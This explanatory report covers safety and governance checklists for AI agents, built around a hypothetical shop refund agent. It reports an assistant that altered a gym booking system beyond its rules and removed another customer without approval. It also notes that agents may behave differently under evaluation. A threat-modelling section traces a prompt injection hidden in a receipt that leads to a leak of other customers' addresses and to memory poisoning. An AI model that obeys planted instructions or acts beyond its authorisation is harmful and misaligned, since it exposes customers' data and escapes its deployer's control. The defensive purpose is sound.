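# Safety and governance checklists for AI agents, from design to operation

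## What AI agents are and why their checks are spread over a lifecycle

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. It can look things up, change records, send messages or make payments, and it uses each result to decide what to do next, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Organisations that build or use agents increasingly follow checklists of safety and governance measures. Some items apply while engineers design the agent, some before it goes into service, and some for as long as it runs. Most of these checklists are advice, but a few of the items are legally required.

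Nobody has settled exactly where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists only common features of agents: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree, with a system being more agentic if it pursues harder goals, works in more complicated surroundings, copes better with the unexpected and needs less supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, draws the plainest contrast, which is that agents carry out actions over time while chat systems provide advice or outputs.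 The checklists are built around this difference because a person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas an agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, has already taken effect.

### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop hands its refund requests to an agent. The agent has three tools, which are functions it can call to read from or change another system. One reads orders from the shop's database: what the customer bought, the price, the delivery record, and the customer's name, postal address and email address. Another issues refunds through the shop's payment provider. The third sends emails to customers in the shop's name. The agent also reads customers' messages, and anyone can send it one.

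Suppose a customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model reads the message. Its instructions, written by the shop's engineers, set out the agent's role and the refund policy. Its memory holds the earlier messages in the conversation and perhaps notes on the customer's previous claims. A chatbot can also have a model, instructions and memory, which IMDA counts as the parts of any simple LLM application.

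The model first makes a plan: find the order, check the delivery date, compare the claim with the policy, pay, and write to the customer. It then calls the tools one after another and uses each result in its reasoning. Protocols, which are shared formats for these exchanges, connect the agent with its tools and with other agents. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning steps, tool calls and results.

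Two more parts are for safety, and IMDA added them to its list of core components only when it revised the framework in May 2026. Controls, which limit the agent, include access controls on what it may see, use or change, guardrails that monitor and constrain its behaviour, and requirements for human approval. Logging and monitoring record what the agent did. In the shop, an access control could stop the agent from altering prices, a guardrail could block an email containing someone else's address, and the log would show which order the agent had looked at before it paid.

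### Action space and autonomy

Two organizations could build very different agents from the same model. Part of the difference is the action space, the set of actions that an agent is able and permitted to take. An agent's tools and permissions determine its action space. An agent that works only in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, cannot affect any other system, whereas one that can write to the company's databases or to outside services can affect a good deal. Computer-use agents, which click, scroll and type in a browser as a person would, have the largest action spaces.

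Autonomy is how far an agent decides for itself how to act. An agent told to use its own judgement has more autonomy than one given a detailed procedure to follow. Autonomy also depends on human involvement, which IMDA describes as a range from a person approving every action, to approving significant steps, to approving only critical steps, to at most auditing the record afterwards.

The two properties vary independently. IMDA's own illustration is a software-engineering agent, and the same grid works for refunds:

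| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Looks up one order at a time by a fixed procedure and drafts a reply, which an employee sends | Reads orders, pays refunds and sends emails, but waits for an employee's approval before each payment or email |
| **More autonomy** | Decides for itself which orders to read and how to investigate a claim, but cannot pay or send anything | Investigates, pays and writes to customers on its own judgement |

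An agent in the bottom-left cell cannot pay out money, however badly it reasons, though it still reads many home addresses. IMDA's list of risk factors links the scope of an agent's actions to how severe a failure would be, and its autonomy to how likely a failure is. Removing a tool therefore limits the damage, while adding an approval step makes a mistake less likely, provided that the approver is paying attention.

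### What can go wrong

IMDA sorts the harm that agents do into five kinds, and the refund agent is capable of all of them:

- Erroneous actions are plain mistakes, such as a refund for the wrong order.
- Unauthorised actions fall outside the agent's permitted scope. The agent might pay out a large sum that company policy reserves for a manager.
- Biased or unfair actions treat groups of people differently. If the agent trusts fluent complaints and doubts clumsy ones, customers who write in a second language get their money back less often.
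- Data breaches expose sensitive data or wrongly change it. The agent might send one customer's address to another, perhaps because of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.
- Disruption of connected systems covers damage to whatever the agent touches, for instance when it repeats a failed payment request until the payment provider's service slows down.

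Most of the faults in agents are of familiar kinds, inherited from ordinary software and LLMs. But an agent's faults show up in its actions, some of which are hard to reverse. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments, which are the refund agent's two most useful abilities.

Speed makes all five worse, because an agent can act many times before anyone looks. Having people watch it continuously is a weak remedy. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The other aggravating factor is that agents chain steps together. In IMDA's example, a supply-chain agent invents a stock figure, and later steps rely on it and order far too much or too little.

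Shavit and colleagues point out that even rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. If handling a refund takes six steps, each with a 99% chance of going right, and errors are independent and uncorrected, then about 94% of runs (0.99⁶) are error-free. A shop with a thousand refund requests a day would have about 59 faulty runs daily. With twenty steps, about 82% of runs would be error-free. Real agents will do better or worse than this estimate. A good agent may notice and fix a mistake, while one that has misread the refund policy will make the same mistake in every run.

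Attackers can also use the chain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case similar to the shop's. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. It adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on old permission decisions instead of verifying each request. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, even if those agents had passed all their tests.

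### Who could have stopped it, and when

Usually several parties could have prevented a harm, at different times. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that made the model could have made it more reliable. The company that ran the assistant could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have withheld the authority to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Because each party can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on baseline practices for each one, and at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

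The names for the parties involved are now fairly settled. The model developer makes the underlying model. The agent developer, or simply the developer, builds the agent around that model, with its instructions, tools and controls. The deployer uses the agent in its own work or offers it to customers. Platform providers supply the environment in which the agent runs, often a cloud service, and users give it tasks or work with its output. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A shop whose own engineers build its refund agent is both developer and deployer. If the shop buys the agent from a vendor, the vendor is the developer, and the shop may see little of how the agent works. In either case, the users are the customers who write in and the staff who deal with the agent's output. Older texts divide the roles differently. For example, the "system deployer" of Shavit and colleagues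 both builds and operates the agent.

A single safeguard can need several of these parties. One example is least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) divide this work among three parties in a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety. The developer ties permissions to the task. The deployer adjusts them to its own setting and decides which actions need fresh authorisation. The cloud platform provides the isolated environment, without which the other two can enforce little.

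The same report groups the work into three phases: design, testing and release, and operation. Design comes first because it determines what the agent can do, and Bengio and colleagues argue that the chance to build in meaningful controls can shrink substantially once an agent is in use. Testing shows how the agent behaves with its tools, but some checks have to continue during operation, partly because real settings produce situations that no tester thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that LLM-based agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them.

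Bengio and colleagues admit that the phases fit agents imperfectly. The standard stages suit systems with fairly clear boundaries between development, validation and deployment, but an agent that acts over many steps with little supervision blurs those boundaries. For example, a shop that gives its refund agent a fourth tool after six months of operation is making a design decision after deployment. Bengio and colleagues still keep the phases, mainly so that their principles match existing standards and regulation.

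### Advice, company rules and legal duties

The same check, such as "A manager approves refunds above a set amount", can carry different force depending on who wrote it. It may be only a recommendation. The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is meant for voluntary use, and Singapore's framework is also guidance. The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop whose agent moves money and reads home addresses has arguably already gone beyond that advice, but the advice carries no penalty of its own.

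A company can also set binding rules for its own agents. IMDA reports that Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request before its own agent went live, by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer must sign off. It may not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. The drug company MSD is installing software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. Rules like these can be stricter than any public guidance, but the company that made them can also relax them. Dayos plans to reconsider which requests its agent may not handle as safeguards improve.

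Legal duties are imposed and enforced from outside, some under the EU AI Act and others under older laws. In October 2026, four UK regulators, for competition, finance, data protection and communications, issued DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), followed in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed, and firms that offer them must work out which of these activities require authorisation.

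Items can move from one category to another. Shavit and colleagues thought agreed practices might come to inform what courts regard as reasonable care. Least privilege may be moving in that direction. Bengio and colleagues write that it is not yet an enforceable regulation, but that official guidance in several countries already presents it as a baseline requirement.

### From AI lifecycles to agent checklists

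Spreading checks over a lifecycle predates today's AI agents. In 2022 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Information technology* (standard 22989), which set out common terms for the field and a lifecycle that runs from inception through design, verification, deployment and operation to retirement. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the American framework, adapted a similar scheme from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and put more weight on testing throughout. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023) then adapted two general engineering standards to systems based on machine learning and heuristics. All three documents cover AI systems in general.

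That last standard appeared in December 2023, the same month as the paper by Shavit and colleagues, which dealt specifically with agents. They proposed seven practices, from checking that an agent suits its task to ensuring that someone can switch it off, and called the list an initial outline. For most of the practices, they raised open questions about how to apply them. They did not cover how to keep attackers from hijacking an agent, though they expected this to become a significant challenge. In the same month, OpenAI (2023) issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks from its models.

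Several official frameworks for agents came out in 2026. Singapore's minister for digital development presented the first version of IMDA's framework at Davos on 22 January. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The six cyber agencies published theirs in May, with hijacking now among the central concerns. IMDA's revision came out the same month and drew on comments from more than 60 companies. Bengio and colleagues followed in July with ten principles, though they call their findings exploratory. In October three US agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their instructions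 during training or evaluation. It uses the term "super intelligence agents" but defines them in the familiar way, as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools.

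## How the main checklists divide the lifecycle and assign each item

The 2026 checklists contain many of the same checks but put them in different phases. Suppose the online shop decides that an employee must approve every refund above £200. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies place such control points under design. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) covers them shortly before deployment. Bengio and colleagues put human oversight under operation, and IMDA treats it outside the lifecycle, as a question of accountability. Each placement is reasonable, because engineers have to build the pause into the agent, someone has to choose the threshold before launch, and employees then have to read the requests every day. A shop that used only the operation chapter could find on launch day that its agent has no way to pause.

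### Six ways to divide the work

The six cyber agencies follow an ordinary software lifecycle most closely, dividing it into four phases of designing, developing, deploying and operating. They begin each phase with a note on its intended readers. The design advice is mainly for developers, while the advice on deploying and operating is mainly for vendors and the organisations that run agents. The agencies also sort the risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability), but do not pair each group with a phase.

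Bengio and colleagues divide the lifecycle into three stages and assign each of their ten principles to the stage where they think it matters most. IMDA starts from the decisions that a company's managers face. Its framework has four "dimensions": assessing and limiting the risks, making humans accountable, putting technical controls in place, and helping users act responsibly. Only the technical dimension follows the lifecycle, with controls during development, tests before deployment, and gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. Change management applies throughout. One advantage is that managers consider whether to use an agent at all before any engineering starts.

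Huo and colleagues offer a checklist in the strict sense, with ten questions: five for before deployment, three for early deployment and two for sustained use. They build it around the agent's trajectory because many failures are visible only there. But none of the questions covers whether the agent needs all its tools, so a shop could answer yes to all ten even if its refund agent could also change prices.

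*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", surveys the ways attackers can attack agents and is written for security engineers. It ends with a playbook that merges design and development into one pre-deployment phase, follows it with deployment and runtime, and gives incident response its own phase. Two short checklists follow the playbook, one with ten lines on secure deployment and the other with six on monitoring and incidents.

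*AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, an entry in Amazon Web Services' guidance on agentic AI, lists five states an agent can be in: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. ("SME" means subject-matter expert.) The scheme suits a company with dozens or hundreds of agents, which needs to know what each one is doing and who looks after it. The last two states cover the end of an agent's life, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

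The word "production" can cause trouble when a company combines checklists. In manufacturing and systems engineering, it means the stage at which people build the thing, before anyone uses it, but software engineers usually mean live use. In AWS's scheme, for example, an agent in development handles no production traffic, and Huo and colleagues want a full test in an environment that mirrors production. If a contract requires a vendor to finish its security checks "before production", the shop and the vendor may expect different deadlines. Safer wording would be "before the agent deals with real customers".

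### Ten hazards and their principles

Bengio and colleagues explain most explicitly which check is meant to counter which risk. They collected ten hazards and paired each with a principle to counter it. The agent developer and the deployer have duties under all ten principles, and the last column of the table lists any other companies that have their own duties under a principle.

| Hazard | Principle | Phase | Others with their own duties |
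|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains or uses more power than its task needs | Least privilege | Design | Cloud platform |
| Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority | Traceable identity | Design | Model developer, cloud platform |
| No record exists of what the agent did | Auditability | Design | None |
| The agent goes into use before anyone knows how it fails | Validated deployment | Testing and release | Outside evaluator |
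| Attackers exploit the agent in ways that ordinary robustness tests miss | Adversarial resilience | Testing and release | Model developer, cloud platform |
| Several agents together cause failures that spread and compound | Multi-agent stability | Testing and release | None |
| The running agent drifts from its approved behaviour and nobody notices | Runtime assurance | Operation | Cloud platform |
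| Nobody can stop, pause or reverse a harmful action | Interruptibility | Operation | None |
| People cannot follow the agent's reasons for acting | Legibility | Operation | None |
| The agent takes a serious or irreversible action without meaningful human review | Human oversight | Operation | None |

The ten principles in the table are not equally settled. Bengio and colleagues find the most agreement on the design principles, both among governments and in what developers already do. Testing and deployment have fewer established practices, and multi-agent stability is among the newest principles. Testing has nonetheless received considerable research attention. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, and testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions. The smallest share went to requirements,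 which define what an agent should do and within what limits.

The ten principles don't cover some harms. Biased or unfair action is one of IMDA's five types of harm, but none of the principles is devoted to whether, for example, a shop's customers who write in a second language get fewer refunds. This is because Bengio and colleagues leave out risks that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless acting as an agent makes those risks worse or changes them. They also leave out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals effectively. The ten principles therefore have to be used with an ordinary AI checklist.

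The agreement among these six lists shows that they are compatible, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because the lists were not all developed independently. Bengio and colleagues took their hazards partly from the cyber agencies' guidance and cite IMDA's framework under most of their principles, and an IMDA official sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

### What an item contains

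Huo and colleagues write each item in three parts: a question, a reason and a method. Their first question is whether the organisation has a system for capturing trajectories. The reason is that without one, nobody can debug a failure after deployment or learn from the agent's behaviour at scale. The method is to record all reasoning steps, tool calls and observations in a searchable form, index the records by task, date and outcome, and keep them for at least as long as the rollout lasts.

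What the format lacks is a place for evidence that the answer is yes, and for the name of the person who answers for it. The shop's engineers could tick the box in good faith because their logging software is running. But the cyber agencies warn that tools may operate outside the boundary of a system's monitoring. In that case the trajectory would show that the agent asked for a £40 refund, and might not show what the payment provider did with the request. A fuller version of the item, written for the shop, might look like this:

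- Question: Can we reconstruct every refund that the agent has made?
- Reason: Without the full record, we cannot find out why a refund went wrong, or whether the same mistake affected other customers.
- Method: Log every message, reasoning step, tool call and result, and store the payment provider's reference number with each refund.
- Evidence: Once a month, someone from outside the agent team picks 20 refunds at random from the payment provider's own records and looks for the matching trajectories. All 20 must be there.
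- Owner: The head of payments, by name, with a named deputy.

The sample comes from the payment provider because a sample from the shop's logs could not include a refund that the logs had missed.

Writing an item out like this also reveals conflicts with other items. A customer may complain months after the rollout has ended, which is a reason to keep trajectories longer than Huo and colleagues' minimum. But the trajectories contain names and home addresses. Dehghantanha puts unalterable logs and a plan for redacting personal data on the same line of the deployment checklist, and these requirements conflict because nobody can remove an address from a log that can't be altered. The shop would have to remove or mask the personal details before writing the log entry.

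Other lists use other formats. For each practice, AWS describes the desired outcome, common mistakes, benefits, the level of risk from skipping it, and the steps to take. Its outcomes come close to being evidence. For example, one is that every agent has a documented state, which an auditor can check in the company's register of agents. By contrast, Dehghantanha's line on sandboxes consists of a few technical settings, such as caps on processor time and memory. That is enough for an engineer who already knows the reason for them, but not much use to a manager deciding whether to pay for them.

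Some items have no agreed standard of evidence yet. Huo and colleagues' tenth question is whether the organisation has measured and reported how adequate its testing was, but they also write that agent testing has no widely accepted standard of adequacy. A team can still report which kinds of failure it tried to provoke, but its yes will not mean the same as another team's.

The lists also differ on ownership. AWS calls for one named expert for each agent, accountable for its behaviour, performance and eventual retirement. IMDA divides the work among four groups: leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor, security teams set baseline protections and attack the system to find weaknesses, and users report problems. The two arrangements can be combined, with one person accountable for the agent and other people responsible for individual items. In one of IMDA's cases,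 the professional services firm PwC Singapore has an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for its responsible use, while a technology risk team advises on controls, the firm's AI Factory builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

### Which company does what

When several companies are involved, the items also need to be divided among them. Under nearly every principle, Bengio and colleagues have the agent developer build a mechanism and the deployer configure it. For interruptibility, the developer builds a stop control that operates outside the agent's own reasoning, and the deployer decides how serious an anomaly has to be before someone uses it. For legibility, the developer builds a display that explains the agent's plan and tool choices, and the deployer chooses which decisions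 it should flag to users.

Cloud platforms have separate duties under four principles. They supply isolated environments, tie credentials to those environments so that stolen ones don't work elsewhere, offer testing infrastructure such as automatic vulnerability scans, and clear an agent's session memory when the session ends. Model developers have duties under only two. They must provide verifiable information about the model and signal material changes to it, and they must test it against attacks before release. Their share is small because of the report's scope, since most of their work concerns the inherited risks that Bengio and colleagues set aside.

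They also list shared responsibilities, which they often assign to whoever controls the relevant part of the system. If several agents work together, for example, the company that runs the software coordinating them should keep the audit trail coherent. The rule is sensible, but the companies have to work out in advance who controls each part. It also misses some parties, such as the suppliers of tools, which IMDA includes in its map of the industry but to which Bengio and colleagues give no duties of their own. The shop's payment provider is such a supplier, and it may be better placed than anyone else to block a suspicious refund.

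Another dispute is over who should have the final say over a particular action. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares two answers. One gives special authority to the makers of the most capable models, who know those models best and may see dangers first. The other gives it to the organisation that authorises the action and bears the consequences. Wang prefers the second for actions inside a business, but accepts strong controls by model makers on what their models can do. For example, a model's maker cannot know whether a £300 refund to a particular customer is reasonable, and will not pay for it if it is wrong. In Wang's reading of public frameworks from five jurisdictions, Singapore's and NIST's strongly favour the deployer, while the EU's leans towards the provider but leaves deployers with real duties. This classification is one author's judgement, but on Singapore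 it matches IMDA's statement that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do.

### When the deployer cannot see inside

That accountability is hardest to meet when the deployer has bought the agent. A shop that licenses its refund agent from a vendor may never see the agent's instructions, its test results or the name of the underlying model. IMDA lists getting an agent from an outside provider among the factors that make a failure more likely, because the deployer has less visibility and control.

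The cyber agencies suggest that operators use the design and development items when choosing an agent. For example, an operator can apply "Limit the agent's permissions" by asking the vendor which permissions the agent needs and whether the operator can withhold the rest. IMDA gives more detail on what the buyer should obtain. The contract should make clear who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and the vendor should disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. The buyer should also ask for technical features, such as access keys with a limited scope, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, IMDA advises the buyer to consider another product, build one in-house, or give the agent a narrower job, such as one without sensitive data.

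A large buyer can also contain a vendor's agent without the vendor's help. MSD, which has 75,000 employees, restricts each agent built into a vendor's software to that software by default. It reasons that each vendor will have tested its agent on its own platform, but that actions across platforms may not have been tested exhaustively.

A small shop has less bargaining power, but it still controls what it connects to the agent. It can set a maximum refund with its payment provider, if the provider allows it, give the agent a view of the order database without postal addresses, and keep its own log of every request that reaches its systems. These controls don't depend on the vendor's honesty or skill. However, the shop cannot examine the agent's reasoning, and it will learn of a change of model only if the vendor tells it. For those items, the vendor's statements may be the only evidence,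 and the shop has to decide whether that is enough for an agent that pays out money.

### Do agents make the phases meaningless?

One objection to all these schemes is that agents do not move neatly from one phase to the next. Ge and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic's engineering blog about Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends out several others to search and then combines their findings. After its release, users reported that it missed readily available information, and the team could not tell whether bad queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools were to blame until it added tracing to the live system. Most of the checklists would put tracing in design or before deployment. Updates were also difficult because a new version could reach agents that were halfway through a task, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved the traffic over gradually.

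The checklists also blur these stages. Dehghantanha puts maintenance under pre-deployment but repeats one of its conditions under runtime, that no update may increase the rate of unsafe actions for any type of attack. Huo and colleagues wait until the agent is in sustained use to ask whether testing is adequate.

Bengio and colleagues concede that the phases fit agents imperfectly. They reply that the stages are only a "coordinating structure" that shows where people can reduce a risk, and that finding and reducing risks continues throughout. Ge and colleagues partly support this from software engineering, where lifecycle activities can repeat and run at the same time. The objection therefore rules out only a strict reading in which each phase closes for good.

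But companies do sometimes read phases that way, especially when each one ends with a signature. An employee can't tell from the word "coordinating" when to reopen a finished item. IMDA is more useful here because it asks organisations to define what triggers a change review, and to reassess the original risks if monitoring turns up an anomaly. AWS attaches criteria and approvals to each change of state, but these alone would miss a new tool added to the refund agent in production, because the agent's state doesn't change.

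Agents that learn from their own work are the hardest case. Huo and colleagues' ninth question is whether the organisation is turning lessons from past trajectories into reusable knowledge, and their method includes updating the agent's instructions, memory or tools, so following the checklist means redesigning the agent while it is in use. They ask, without answering, who audits a change an agent makes to its own behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues list self-improving agents among the gaps in their report. If the refund agent learned from past cases to trust complaints that contain a certain phrase, there would be no release date and no engineer to request a review, so the shop would have to notice the change from the refunds.

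## Design: choosing the task and limiting what the agent can do

The first design question is whether the job needs an agent. IMDA notes that some tasks are better suited to a deterministic workflow, which is ordinary software that follows fixed steps and always gives the same output for the same input. If the shop refunds any unopened item returned within 30 days, a few lines of code can compare the dates and issue the refund. An agent becomes useful for the cracked kettle, because the customer describes the problem in their own words and the refund policy needs some interpretation. The shop could give damage claims to the agent and leave unopened returns to ordinary code.

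### Scoring the risk of a task

IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood (how probable a failure is) and impact (how bad it would be). Its framework lists factors that raise each one. Here they are with the refund agent filled in:

| Factor | Raises | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance for error, or many business processes that depend on the agent | Impact | Payments call for accuracy, though a single wrong refund is a small loss |
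| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Names and home addresses, with more at stake if the agent's memory keeps them between conversations |
| Access to external systems | Both | It can leak data to outsiders or flood the payment provider with requests, and strangers can send it malicious text |
| Wide scope of action | Impact | Two of its three tools change something outside the agent |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | Impact | Payments and emails |
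| Autonomy | Likelihood | Depends on how closely the shop's procedure fixes each step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Damage claims require judgement |
| An outside supplier | Likelihood | Only if the shop buys the agent |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Low, with one agent working alone |

IMDA doesn't weight these factors or set pass marks for them, so two managers could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Dayos, the automation company that sorted its own IT requests by risk, found a way to turn such factors into a decision.

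Dayos sells Hero, an agent platform that works on top of business software such as Oracle and SAP. It used Hero to replace its own ticketing system, which took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Its three questions, on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, put each type of ticket into one of three tiers, and the tier determined how the agent would reason and how much it could do alone:

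- Tier 1 holds 60% of tickets, such as password resets, access requests and status enquiries. Dayos rated these as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part, but every two weeks a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence scores.
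- Tier 2 holds 30%, such as updates to the chart of accounts and failed connections between systems. These are moderately severe and only partly reversible. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up a probable cause with a proposed fix, and nothing runs until a qualified engineer has signed it off.
- Tier 3 holds the remaining 10%: live software releases, security changes and changes to permissions. The agent does not touch them.

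The method is quick and easy to explain, but none of the three questions covers how likely the agent is to make a mistake. A type of ticket that the agent often gets wrong could still be placed in Tier 1, where only the fortnightly audit would reveal the problem. "Fully reversible" also overstates how well an access request can be undone. An administrator can withdraw access within seconds, but that doesn't recover any files an impostor copied in the meantime, and in Tier 1 the impostor would be the person confirming the agent's proposal. IMDA's account of the case gives the savings but no error rates.

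The shop can put its own agent's actions through the same questions:

| Action | If it goes wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Can an employee check it first? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | A stranger learns a home address | No | No, there are too many | Automatic, but only for the customer's own orders |
| Send a standard acknowledgement | Mild confusion | No, but it hardly matters | Not worth the time | Automatic |
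| Refund up to £200 to the original card | A loss of up to £200 | Only if the customer agrees to pay again | Not every one | Automatic, with a daily cap and sample audits |
| Refund more than £200 | A larger loss | Only if the customer agrees to pay again | Yes, there are few | An employee approves |
| Send an email in the agent's own words | A false promise, or another customer's details | No | Yes, if most replies use templates | An employee approves |
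| Pay a refund to a different card | Fraud | Rarely | Yes, but fraud is hard to spot from the request | The agent may not do it |

Under Dayos's definitions, no refund belongs in Tier 1, because none is fully reversible. But if the shop gets a thousand requests a day and an employee spends two minutes on each, checking them all takes over 33 hours of work a day. Employees would probably start approving requests without reading them. The decision in the third row therefore allows an irreversible action because the loss is small.

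That reasoning only works if the total is small too. If the only limit is £200 per refund, a faulty or hijacked agent could pay out £200,000 over a thousand requests. If genuine refunds come to about £20,000 on a busy day, a daily cap of £25,000 cuts the worst case to an eighth.

### Following one message through the agent

Threat modelling means working out, step by step, how an attacker could make the agent do harm. IMDA recommends it alongside risk scoring, since engineers can design against a specific sequence of events more easily than against a general risk such as "data breach". It also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping all of the agent's workflows and following untrusted data through them. For the method, IMDA refers readers to Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA). CSA's *Securing Agentic AI*, published in June 2026 after a public consultation, covers how to map an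 agent's workflows and find the points that an attacker could exploit, with examples such as client onboarding and fraud detection.

A customer complaining about a kettle might attach a receipt that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the agent to look up other recent orders and include them in its reply.

1. The message arrives through the shop's contact form. Anyone can use the form, so the engineers mark the message and its attachment as tainted.
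2. The shop's software puts the text of both into the model's context, which is all the text that the model works from. The shop's instructions are in there too, and the model cannot reliably tell which text has authority over it.
3. The model makes a plan. If it takes the hidden line for an instruction, the plan now includes a search through other people's orders. The plan is tainted as well, because it derives from the message.
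4. The agent calls the order tool, and the database returns names and addresses.
5. The agent writes a reply containing them, and the email tool sends it.
6. The agent saves a note about the conversation. If the hidden text also influenced the note, it might say that this customer's claims need no photograph. Next month the agent reads the note as the shop's own record. This is memory poisoning, one of the common threats that IMDA names.

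The shop could stop the attack at step 4 of the trace with an order tool that returns only the signed-in customer's orders. Restricting emails to the address on the order would not help here, because the attacker is the customer and owns that address. For step 6, the shop could let the agent save only fixed fields, such as the date and outcome of a claim, so that no sentence from a customer is carried into a later conversation.

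Tracing also reveals entry points that nobody had thought of. IMDA considers an internal knowledge base maintained by a trusted team less exposed than the open web. The shop's order database looks internal, but it includes text typed by customers, such as delivery instructions. An attacker could place an order, put the malicious text in the delivery instructions, and send a complaint a week later that contains nothing suspicious.

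Dehghantanha draws such paths as a graph. Each node is a stage of the attack, and each link is labelled with the attacker's technique and the condition it depends on, so engineers can see which links are easiest to break. In one example, a coding assistant reads a project's description page, finds a planted instruction to download a program, and runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar path, in which an attacker sends phishing emails to an agent that monitors an inbox.

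Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted generator of code and having other software check its output before anything executes it. Built-in guardrails help, but Dehghantanha wants operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This caution is reasonable even for a model that refuses nearly all such instructions, because an attacker can keep sending the shop messages until one works. Adversarial tests before release can then check whether the breaks in the chain hold.

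### Giving the agent less access

An order tool that returns only one customer's orders is an example of least privilege. In older systems, an administrator typically sets an account's permissions once, according to what its owner's job requires. An agent's job changes from one request to the next, so its permissions should change too. For the kettle request, the refund agent needs permission to read one order and refund at most the kettle's price, and only until the conversation ends.

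*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) ranks agents on five levels by what they can reach and change. At the lowest level, an agent works only with the text it receives. The next level adds safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields. At the third level, an agent can read outside sources but can't change them. Agents at the top two levels can write to other systems. These levels differ in how hard the result is to undo, so a draft is on the fourth level and a payment is on the fifth.

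A recent case from Australia shows the risk that write access adds. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported in August that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the change. A read-only assistant could have told its user that the class was full. Even a write tool would have been safe enough if it could only book a free place in the user's own name.

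Read-only access has its own risks, as the trace of the receipt showed. The order tool can't change anything, but an agent that also has the email tool can send out the shop's whole customer list. The shop therefore has to assess the risks of its tools in combination.

Safin and Balta describe three ways to reduce what an agent can do. The simplest is to remove a tool. The second, which they call tool fencing, keeps the tool but restricts either what it can reach (only this customer's orders) or the values it accepts (no refund above the price paid). The tool itself checks each call and rejects any that falls outside these limits.

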